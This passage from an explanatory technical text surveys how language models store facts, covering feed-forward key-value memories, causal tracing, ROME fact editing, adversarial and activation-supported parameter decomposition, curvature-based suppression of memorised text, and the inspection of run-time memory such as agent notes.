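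The wording of the question also contributes to the answer. Suppose that information about the tower adds 3 to the scores of "Seattle" and "tower", while the phrase "in the city of" adds 2 to the score of every city. "Seattle" then gets 5, "tower" 3 and "Paris" 2. Either contribution alone would leave "Seattle" tied, with "tower" in the first case and "Paris" in the second. Analyses of factual recall have found this kind of addition in real models, where several independent contributions single out the right answer only when combined. Even a simple fact may therefore have more than one source in the weights.

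### Reading the keys and values of a feed-forward layer

Written out neuron by neuron, the key-value formula for a feed-forward layer is

output = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

The function f turns the match between the input x and the key kᵢ into the strength at which neuron i adds its value vᵢ. Attention weights must sum to 1, but the strengths in a feed-forward layer don't have to, so hundreds of values can contribute strongly at once. Many newer models compute each strength by multiplying two matches but still add up the values in the same way.

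Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined what the keys and values stand for in a model trained on Wikipedia text. The model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They sampled ten keys per layer and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students then described every pattern that at least three of the 25 shared. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the first nine layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often concerned meaning, such as describing a television series.

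Geva and colleagues read the values by multiplying each one by the model's output matrix, much as the logit lens does with activations. If a neuron stores a rule like "after this pattern, expect this word", the top word for its value should be the word that followed the text that most activated its key. This almost never happened in the first ten layers. In the upper layers, it happened for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Keys and values are therefore connected, but this simple reading fails for the great majority of neurons.

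Single neurons also rarely determine what a layer contributes. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word matched none of its neurons' top words. When there was a match, it was usually a very common word, such as "the" or "of". A feed-forward layer's output is usually a blend of hundreds of neurons' outputs, even though the formula makes the layer look like a table with one fact per row.

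### Are these neurons as readable as sparse autoencoder features?

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, but it has to learn those vectors separately. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra training makes the units easier to interpret. They ran a standard set of benchmarks on sparse autoencoders and on the feed-forward neurons of trained and untrained networks. The table gives results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

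| Measure | SAE features | Feed-forward neurons | Untrained neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a written description predicts when a unit is active | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of a probe that uses only a few units | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Separation of two concepts that often occur together | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Feature absorption (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Keeping only the ten most active neurons at each token raised their description score to 0.77, close to the SAE's score. But the untrained neurons scored 0.68, so most of what this benchmark measures is unrelated to learned content. The results are a stronger reason to use neurons as a baseline for SAEs than to think either kind of unit is easy to interpret.

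One of the researchers also inspected 50 neurons and 50 SAE features without being told where each came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B and the study by Geva and colleagues both found a much larger share of readable units, but the studies used different models and different definitions of a readable unit. Geva and colleagues, for example, accepted a pattern shared by three texts out of 25.

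A further benchmark tested whether changing a few neurons or SAE features could alter one property of an entity, such as Japan's capital, while leaving others, such as its continent, intact. These changes almost always left the other properties intact but rarely altered the intended one, with success rates of about 1% for neurons and 0.2% for SAE features. For locating facts, this failure matters more than the similar readability scores, because a clearly labeled unit is of little help if changing it does not change the fact.

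### Causal tracing

Causal tracing looks for the activations that carry a fact, without requiring anyone to interpret them. It uses three runs of the model on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally and the researcher saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about.
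3. In the restoration run, she repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and lets the later layers continue from there.

The effect of that activation is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise on "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring an activation raised it to 0.4, that activation's effect would be 0.399.

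Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single residual-stream vector at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They also found large effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is expected because the model is about to produce the answer there.

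Meng and colleagues ran a further test that supported the role of the feed-forward layers. They restored an early activation but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The restored activation lost most of its effect, so it had depended on the later feed-forward layers. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce a similar change.

Tracing identifies a region of activity, not a set of weights. A restored residual-stream vector contains everything earlier layers added to it. When researchers trace feed-forward layers separately, they usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, which makes the location even less precise.

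### Writing a new value with ROME

Meng and colleagues then tested whether changing the weights in this region would change the fact. In their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), they treat the second matrix of one feed-forward layer as an associative memory whose key is the whole pattern of neuron activity entering the matrix. A fact therefore involves many neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues interpret each neuron as a separate memory.

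To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key k\* by averaging the neuron activity at the name's last token over a set of short random introductions. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" if the layer outputs it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, ROME changes the matrix:

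Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is what must be added to the layer's output for the Space Needle. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect on common keys, so that the outputs for other subjects change as little as possible. The edit is called "rank one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

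We can check the equation on the small memory W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]] from the beginning, with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). At first, k₂ returns (0.6, 1). If it should return (1, 0) instead, the missing part is (0.4, −1). With C built from the two keys, C⁻¹k₂ is (0, 1.25) and the denominator is 1. The new matrix is [[1, 0.5], [0.6, −0.45]], which returns (1, 0) for k₂ and still returns (1, 0.6) for k₁. Adding the correction along k₂ itself, without C, would have changed the output for k₁ to (1.24, 0). A real layer receives far more keys than it has dimensions, so an edit cannot leave the outputs for all the other keys unchanged.

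Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements. They counted how often the false answer became more likely than the true one, for both the original prompt and rephrased prompts. They also checked whether similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, kept the true answer.

| Method | New answer wins | New answer wins when rephrased | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
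|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The new fact also influenced longer texts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, a mistake it had made before the edit. The edit had therefore affected more than one memorised sentence, although nothing in it supported the vaccine claim.

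The *knowledge neurons* in the table come from a method by Dai and others, which uses gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to a correct answer, then changes their values. Its poor result suggests that a few neurons do not hold enough of a fact for changing them to rewrite it. But Dai and others developed the method for BERT, an older type of language model, and the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method. Knowledge neurons can still be useful for observing recall. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, used them to follow models through reasoning tasks. The models sometimes took a shortcut to the answer instead of recalling the facts it should have been based on, and strengthening the recall improved their reasoning.

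### Tracing does not reveal where to edit

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is large. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly. They traced each fact and applied ROME at nine layers. Many facts seemed to lie outside the layers that ROME and its successor normally edit.

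At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success on rephrased prompts and similar subjects, used a second model, or replaced ROME with fine-tuning. They also tried tasks that seem closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all tasks and methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2%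 of the variance. It helped most when they edited the model to give the right answer to a noised prompt, which reproduces the conditions of tracing but has little practical use.

Meng and colleagues had reported a close match between tracing and editing, but they compared averages over many facts. On average, ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts best at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. Both findings can be true, because a layer that is good for editing on average may not be the layer that stores a particular fact.

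### Why a fact can pass through one layer and be overwritten in another

Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the score of "Seattle" whenever the prompt mentions the Space Needle, and layer 9 adds nothing. After noise has wiped out the answer, restoring layer 5's output brings it back but restoring layer 9's does not, so tracing correctly points to layer 5. But if an edit makes layer 9 add 10 to "Paris" for the same subject, the model answers "Paris", even though layer 5 still adds 4 to "Seattle".

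Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation: many layers could store a fact, some of them happen to do so, and an edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. They admit this is puzzling, since the order of a transformer's layers normally matters, and they do not test the explanation. Their main conclusion, that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network rather than where an edit can overwrite the answer, does not depend on it.

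A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer held the original fact. ROME's equation can insert a new pair into any linear map, whatever that map did before. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several linear maps in Mamba, a recurrent model. In practice, editors can skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in language models, uses a software library's default layer. The example with layers 5 and 9 also shows that an edit can change the answer without removing the old fact, which matters when a developer claims to have deleted something.

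An edit can be easier to locate than a fact learned in training. ROME edits a fact by adding a matrix to one layer's weights, and every row of that added matrix is a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this regularity can help identify the edited layer, and how the changed weights can reveal which relation was edited, such as a landmark's location. Ordinary training makes a huge number of small changes to the same weights, so they contain no comparably simple pattern for each fact.

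### Edits that do not carry over

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME changes a fact in only one direction. Changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two separate edits. The first edit changes the layer's output for the key produced when the model reads "Space Needle". A prompt that begins "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" doesn't contain that name, so the layer receives a key for Seattle instead, and the edit leaves the output for that key nearly unchanged.

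The same reasoning suggests that an edit may fail to change the model's output about facts that follow from it. If the Space Needle were in Paris, for example, one could see the Seine from it. To infer this, the model would have to retrieve Paris as the tower's location and then retrieve facts about Paris. ROME chooses v\* so that the model outputs "Paris" after a certain kind of prompt, but it does not require v\* to represent the city in the form that later layers need to retrieve further facts. Some consequences of an edit do appear, as the vaccine in the text about Pierre Curie shows, but rephrased prompts do not test for them.

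ROME's edits change the model's answer to the forward question but not to the reversed one, which suggests that the model has separate routes to what a person would consider one fact. If one edit changed both answers and everything that follows from the fact, that would suggest a single shared record. The one-way edits don't prove that the routes are separate, because an edit could also miss part of a single record.

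### An attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup

Tracing and editing do not show how the weights turn a name into a fact. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work this out neuron by neuron in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. They chose the narrow task of recalling whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They first reduced the computation to five consecutive feed-forward layers, which receive the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The output of these layers gives the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

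A purely linear layer could not do this reliably. Its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, both basketball players, would have to add up to the same total as its outputs for the made-up names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so at least one made-up name would also get a high basketball score. The network has to respond to the combination of names. A single neuron can do this by computing ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is 1 for "Michael" and b is 1 for "Jordan", and both are 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only if both names are present.

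The team's simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each recognise the full names of several athletes directly. Any one neuron would give an ambiguous signal, but together the neurons for Michael Jordan would agree only on facts about him. Three results contradicted this:

- The layers should have worked in parallel, but cutting the connections between them clearly harmed performance.
- The same neurons should have mattered for every fact about an athlete. Over nine facts about Jordan, the neurons' effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts that were both years.
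- The neurons that influenced the answer directly should have combined the two names themselves. By the team's measure, typically only about 23% of the effect arose this way, so earlier layers must have done much of the combining.

A second hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each pair of names into a distinctive code, whether or not the person is famous, and that later layers look up the code. The early layers did break up the additive structure of the input, as this hypothesis predicts. But a probe could already find some information about the sport in those layers, and they responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. The team considers a weaker version of the hypothesis plausible but extremely hard to disprove.

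One neuron in the model was noticeably more active for baseball players. Holding it at its average value raised the model's prediction error on these players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the model used it. But the neuron also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", and the model could still identify many baseball players without it.

The researchers considered their attempt mostly a failure because they could not explain step by step how the weights produce the right sport. They suspect there may be little more to explain. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a network has to memorise the connection, and the intermediate steps need not correspond to any concept. They recommend treating these layers as a lookup table that turns a name into a vector, and studying what the vector contains. This advice has a serious drawback for anyone trying to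 find out what a model has stored, because they must already know which names to look up.

### Storage spread over many components

More recent work also suggests that facts are spread across many components. Experiments on neurons that serve a particular relation, such as a company's headquarters or a person's birthplace, found that no single neuron fully encodes a fact and that some of these neurons also serve other relations. Switching off the neurons for one relation can improve recall of facts about another, presumably because they had been interfering with it. Therefore, if removing a neuron makes one fact disappear, researchers cannot conclude that the neuron stored the whole fact or that it stored nothing else.

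The survey by Jia and colleagues also reports disagreement about the role of attention. Some studies treat feed-forward layers as the main store, while others treat attention as more important. A third approach is to look for "knowledge circuits", the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that together produce a fact. These accounts conflict less if they concern different steps. The feed-forward layers may supply "Seattle" when the model reads the tower's name, but the model could not answer without the attention that copies it to the end of the prompt.

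The survey also describes a 2025 hypothesis by Zhong and others about why feed-forward layers are hard to interpret. ReLU selects keys less sharply than the exponential function used in softmax attention, and they suggest that this encourages networks to store unrelated facts under overlapping keys. If so, the mixing comes partly from the design, and better labels for individual neurons would not remove it.

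Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, construct feed-forward layers that provably map chosen keys to chosen values, rather than searching a trained model for facts. For some sets of input vectors, their construction matches the theoretical limit on facts per parameter. In a companion post, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan and colleagues say it is still unclear how ordinary language models store facts. A hand-built layer may not resemble a trained one, but its contents are known, so researchers could use such layers to test whether a method for locating facts finds the right weights.

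## Can the weights be taken apart into readable pieces?

Causal tracing and ROME start from a fact the researcher already knows. Lenses and activation verbalizers don't need a known fact, but they show only what the current input activates. A memorised phone number that no prompt elicits may never appear in an activation, although it is still in the weights. The weights also stay the same from prompt to prompt, so a researcher who could read them directly would have to do so only once.

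Weights are hard to take apart because infinitely many sets of pairs add up to the same matrix, as the two-by-two memory at the beginning showed. A standard technique, *singular value decomposition* (SVD), picks one set by requiring the pieces to be perpendicular and sorting them by size. But it could not recover the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from that memory because those keys overlap, and given superposition, much of what a network stores probably overlaps too. Newer methods choose among the possible decompositions based on how the network uses its weights on real text.

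### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a small language model into rank-one pieces and a leftover matrix Δ:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Given an incoming activation x, piece c computes (v_c·x)u_c. It reads the activation along the direction v_c and writes its result along u_c. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can overlap in the way that features in superposition do. The method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), trains the pieces to meet four requirements:

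- Together with the leftover, they sum to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- The output stays the same if someone removes the other pieces, fully or partly and in any combination.
- Each piece is as simple as possible. Having rank one ensures part of this, and a penalty on frequently needed pieces encourages training to split those that do several unrelated jobs.

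A second network uses the model's activations to score how much each piece is needed at each token. This score, called *causal importance*, ranges from 0 to 1. A piece that scores 1 must stay at full strength, while one that scores 0 may take any strength from zero to full. Training pushes the scores down but also penalises any change that removing pieces causes in the model's output. There are too many combinations of removals to try them all, so training draws some at random and finds others through an adversarial search, which adjusts the removals step by step to do as much damage to the output as possible.

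Removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be too weak a test, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose three pieces add 5, 3 and −3 to the score of the right word. Removing the last two together leaves the score at 5, but removing only the second lowers it to 2. VPD therefore has to count the last two as needed.

The weaker test would also accept a decomposition that just lists the training data. Suppose a matrix returns every input unchanged, and the training inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For each input x, the decomposition has a piece xxᵀ, which maps x to itself. It also has a leftover equal to minus the third piece, so that everything sums to the original matrix. For each input, everything except that input's own piece can be removed without changing the output. But if an adversary removes only the leftover, the input (0.6, 0.8) produces (1.2, 1.6), twice the right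 answer. A decomposition into two pieces, one for each axis, would also pass this adversarial test.

This requirement seems to prevent a problem with sparse autoencoders, where the number of features depends on how many the researcher asks for. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available pieces, and it always used between 6,500 and 7,000. They also trained *transcoders*, which imitate feed-forward layers with sparse features. The number of features these used grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

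### About 10,000 pieces of a small model

The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues divided its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever measurably important. The model needed an average of 205 pieces at each token. Bushnaq and colleagues did not divide the embedding table, which contained more than half of the parameters. In the experiments on invented facts by Basareh and colleagues, the embedding table held most of the stored information.

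Many pieces respond to something recognisable, one to the word "it", for example, and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". In a test where a language model had to spot the text that did not belong with the others, pieces with an importance above 0.1 scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features. Most pieces of the query and key matrices span several attention heads. Removing one query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, a behaviour that several heads share. An analyst who treats each head as a separate unit would see only part of this mechanism.

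The needed pieces, those with a score above zero, do not fully reproduce the model. The original model's prediction error on new text was 2.71. The error rose only to 2.72 when the researchers used all the pieces without the leftover, but it rose to 2.94 when they kept only the needed ones. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

Resistance to adversarial removal was weaker still. The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities match. It was 0.83 after a 20-step search but 25 after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect resistance would be unreasonable, since an adversary could add up tiny disturbances from machinery that plays almost no part in the answer. Until someone works out how much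 resistance is enough, which they do not know, a low score shows only that a piece is unimportant under the removals tried in training.

### "The princess lost her crown"

In one case study, researchers examined how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", which it does with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this prediction under random and adversarial removals of the other pieces, and found a set of 150.

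Two routes contribute most to the model's prediction. In the first, feed-forward pieces in the earliest layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost". Removing one of the attention pieces on this route changes the model's top prediction to "his". In the second, other feed-forward pieces respond to the verb "lost" and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

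Without random or adversarial removals, the same search returned only six pieces, which correspond almost exactly to these two routes. Alone, they give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, and they also work for "The lady lost her crown". But they are not the whole mechanism, because they promote the right word without suppressing the parts of the network that favour other words. When an adversary could choose which of the remaining pieces to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the set of 150.

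Closing an angle bracket in "< u , v >" gave a similar result, with 158 pieces under adversarial removal and 14 without it. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier work on small circuits has the same flaw, because it also checked them without adversarial removals. They did not fully interpret the set of 150. Their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but nobody could calculate the output from them alone.

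### A hand edit

If a piece has a clear job, a researcher should be able to change that job directly. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a feed-forward piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They kept its reading direction v and replaced its writing direction u with a new one, u′, that raises the score of the letter "o":

W′ = W + (u′ − u)vᵀ

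The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Like a ROME edit, this change adds a single rank-one matrix, but the direction it reads from came from the decomposition rather than from a known fact.

The researchers compared the edit with a small trained change to the same matrix. When trained on only 10 examples, the change disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did for the same effect, but it did no better on text in general. When trained on 947 examples, it did better on both. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had a few pieces devoted almost exclusively to emoticons. The edit is good evidence that they understood what this piece does, but it does not show that most pieces are as easy to edit.

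### What running the model contributes

VPD decomposes weights, but it depends on data at every step. The importance scores come from activations, the training objective compares outputs on sample texts, and researchers label each piece by looking at the texts where it is important. If no sample text makes the network retrieve a stored phone number, nothing in the training favors a separate piece for that number.

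Such content could also lie outside the pieces that researchers examine. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, for a total of 18,432. If they have full rank, as trained matrices usually do, 10,000 rank-one pieces cannot rebuild them exactly. The rest of the weights must lie in the leftover and in the roughly 29,000 pieces that were almost never important. That part of the weights has little effect on ordinary text, but it may still store something.

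### Scaling to Qwen-3-8B

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) relies even more on activations. Its method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), learns features of the residual stream and pieces of a weight matrix together. Each feature is paired with one piece and switches it on. If feature 7 is active at a token, piece 7 adds (v₇·x)u₇ to the matrix's output. ASPD trains the features to reconstruct the activation and the active pieces to reconstruct the matrix's output. It therefore checks the pieces at the matrix's own output, whereas VPD mainly uses the model's final output, and that training signal has to pass back through all the later layers.

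This made it practical to work on Qwen-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, though Cao and colleagues decomposed only one of its matrices, the output matrix of attention layer 17. They trained 36,864 pieces on 2 billion tokens, with an average of 32 active at a time. They then gave a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 57% of the time with ASPD's pieces and 22% with VPD's, compared with 20% for guessing. It did as well with a transcoder's pieces as with ASPD's, at 60%.

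They also deleted the pieces that seemed to have the most influence on a chosen feature and compared the change in that feature with the change in others. By this measure, deleting ASPD pieces was 6.7 times as selective as deleting random ones, and 11.1 times as selective for groups of features. For VPD, the figures were 0.9 and 0.8, so its selected pieces did no better than random ones. But even with ASPD, the change in a single target feature was only about 5% of the change in the others. The transcoder's result was nearly the same, so ASPD's larger advantage over random deletion partly reflects how unselective its random deletions were.

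Cao and colleagues ran this comparison on their own method, so it needs independent confirmation. The two methods' decompositions also describe different things. VPD requires that the pieces sum to the weights and that the output be preserved when pieces are removed separately. Cao and colleagues dropped both requirements because they did not consistently help. An ASPD decomposition therefore describes what a matrix does on typical activations, but does not account for everything the matrix contains.

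The researchers decomposed all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looked for the mechanism that supplies the right name in sentences like Munigety's about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads involved, and ASPD found matching pieces inside several of them. Deleting one query piece and one key piece from the weights largely suppressed a head's attention to the repeated name. In a feed-forward layer, a piece that reads features for NBC, ABC and Fox passes its result to another that writes features for news in general. Some pieces were less precise than the researchers had expected. For example, one responded to the token after any name instead of giving a separate signal for the token after "John".

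### Sorting weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, try to find out which parts of the weights the model uses for many texts and which it uses for only a few, rather than what each part does.

They measure the *curvature* of the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. Near the end of training, shifting the weights by a small distance s in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about cs²/2. Earlier studies had found that the loss curves sharply for memorised examples. If a model reproduces a passage only because its weights have exactly the right values, a small shift in some direction makes it get the passage wrong.

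Averaging over many texts reverses this. Suppose a direction used for ordinary grammar has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, so its average is 1. Another direction is used for only one memorised passage and has a curvature of 200 on that text and 0 on the other 999, so its average is 0.2. A second memorised passage will usually depend on a different direction, so the high curvatures do not accumulate in one direction. Memorised text therefore tends to occupy directions that are flat on average.

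Calculating the curvature in every direction is impossible for a large model, because the full table would have as many rows and columns as the model has weights. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation known as K-FAC. For one weight matrix W, they run about 20 million tokens through the model and record the activation a entering the matrix and the gradient g at its output, which measures how the loss responds to changes there. They then average these into two matrices:

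A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ

The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular input directions v_j, and the eigenvalue μ_j is the average squared size of the activations along v_j. The eigenvectors of G are output directions u_i, and the eigenvalue λ_i measures how sensitive the loss is to changes along u_i. Adding a small multiple of u_i v_jᵀ to W changes the loss only if the input has a component along v_j and the loss responds to changes along u_i. K-FAC treats these two conditions as independent and estimates the curvature along u_i v_jᵀ as λ_i μ_j.

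This assumption makes rare content look even flatter. If v_j and u_i are both active with size 1 on the same one token in every 1,000, the true average is 0.001, but K-FAC multiplies their separate averages of 0.001 and gets 0.000001.

To edit the matrix, the researchers write it as a sum of these pairs, W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ. They sort the pairs by estimated curvature and keep the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature. With λ = (4, 1) and μ = (3, 1), the four curvature estimates are the products 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60% of their total, 20, so a threshold of 60% would set the other three coefficients to zero.

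### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues tested the method on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with publicly available training data. They gave it 64 tokens from a training document and counted the passage as memorised if the model continued with exactly the next 48 tokens. At the input to the feed-forward block in layer 22, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23.1% stronger on memorised text than on other text. Activations along the most curved tenth were 26% stronger on the other text. In the bands between, the balance shifted towards the other text as curvature increased.

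They then edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. The table compares the result with an edit based on SVD and with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off. Perplexity measures prediction error on ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Famous quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
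|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

The quotations are the more important test because none of the methods had used them. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed the kind of passage it had trained on, while the curvature edit worked much better on the quotations. But SVD did almost as well without any data, so the results on this model do not show that curvature is needed to find memorised text. The curvature edit's advantage over SVD was clearer in a 1-billion-parameter version, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

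The researchers found further support in an image classifier they trained with random labels on 10% of its images. It could learn those labels only by memorising them. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave 3.5% of these images their memorised label, down from 81.6%, and 66.5% their correct label, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edit had apparently removed the memorised exceptions, so the classifier applied its general rule instead.

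Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memorised text. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the edited language model recited an average of 13.3 tokens of a passage, up from 6.6, and they expect further training could bring back more. They needed examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit, although calculating the directions uses no labels.

### Which abilities depend on flat directions

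The edit affected more than recitation. The next table shows how much of its original score OLMo-2 7B kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

TriviaQA shows the contrast between the two kinds of question especially clearly, because the researchers could ask its questions with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 72.0% with the page, and from 78.0% to 64.8% without it, when the model had to rely on its weights.

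Recall fell more for rarer facts. Recall of companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original, while recall of countries' largest cities hardly changed. This fits the averaging argument, since directions that help with a common fact are useful for many texts. However, the ranking of facts by frequency is only approximate and comes from a different model.

Arithmetic is harder to explain. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word and correctly found flocks of 20, 80 and 160, but gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy rose from 76.4 to 81.2% on true-or-false logic expressions but fell from 62.4 to 39.6% on counting objects. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether the model had memorised many sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that few texts require. Both would look flat on average, so a flat direction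 is one that the sample texts seldom depend on, and it may be used for things other than memorised text.

A later study of image generators also suggests that curvature is more informative about a whole collection than about single items. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how the loss curves as the input image changes, rather than as the weights change. Average curvature on training images diverged from average curvature on new images as the models began to copy their training data. But the curvature of an individual image did not predict how often the model would copy it.

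### Finding mechanisms and separating kinds of content

VPD yields hypotheses about what individual pieces do, and a researcher can test each one by removing or rewriting the piece. The curvature method yields no such hypotheses. Its directions are perpendicular by construction, so it cannot separate overlapping features, and it produces as many pairs of directions as the matrix has entries. Its result applies to the flat directions as a group, so it can be used to reduce recitation without a list of passages. However, the removed directions do not show what those passages said, which the researchers knew only from comparing the model's output with its training data.

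The curvature method also depends on sample text, as VPD does. If the model had stored a phone number but none of the 20 million tokens triggered its recall, the number would contribute nothing to A or G. Its directions could look as flat as random noise in the weights, and an edit might delete the number without anyone learning that the model had stored it.

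## What can be read from memory that changes while the system runs?

A model's trained weights usually stay fixed during use, so researchers can study the same numbers for months. Run-time memory, however, changes with every message or token. The table compares four kinds of run-time memory by what an inspector sees and where a single item is stored.

| Store | What an inspector sees | Where a single item sits |
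|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Sentences | In a passage that anyone can search for |
| KV cache | A key and a value vector for each token, in every attention layer | At known positions, with traces in later entries |
| Recurrent state | A block of numbers of fixed size | Mixed with all the other items |
| Fast weights | The weights of a small network | Mixed with all the other items, often non-linearly |

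### Text notes

An *agent*, a language model that carries out a long task step by step, often keeps notes in plain text. When its conversation grows too long, the system may also replace the older part with a summary that the model writes, a step called *compaction*. Anyone can read these texts and compare them with the original conversation. An inspector can also easily test whether the agent uses a particular note by changing one line, running the agent again and seeing whether its behaviour changes. This test doesn't require access to activations.

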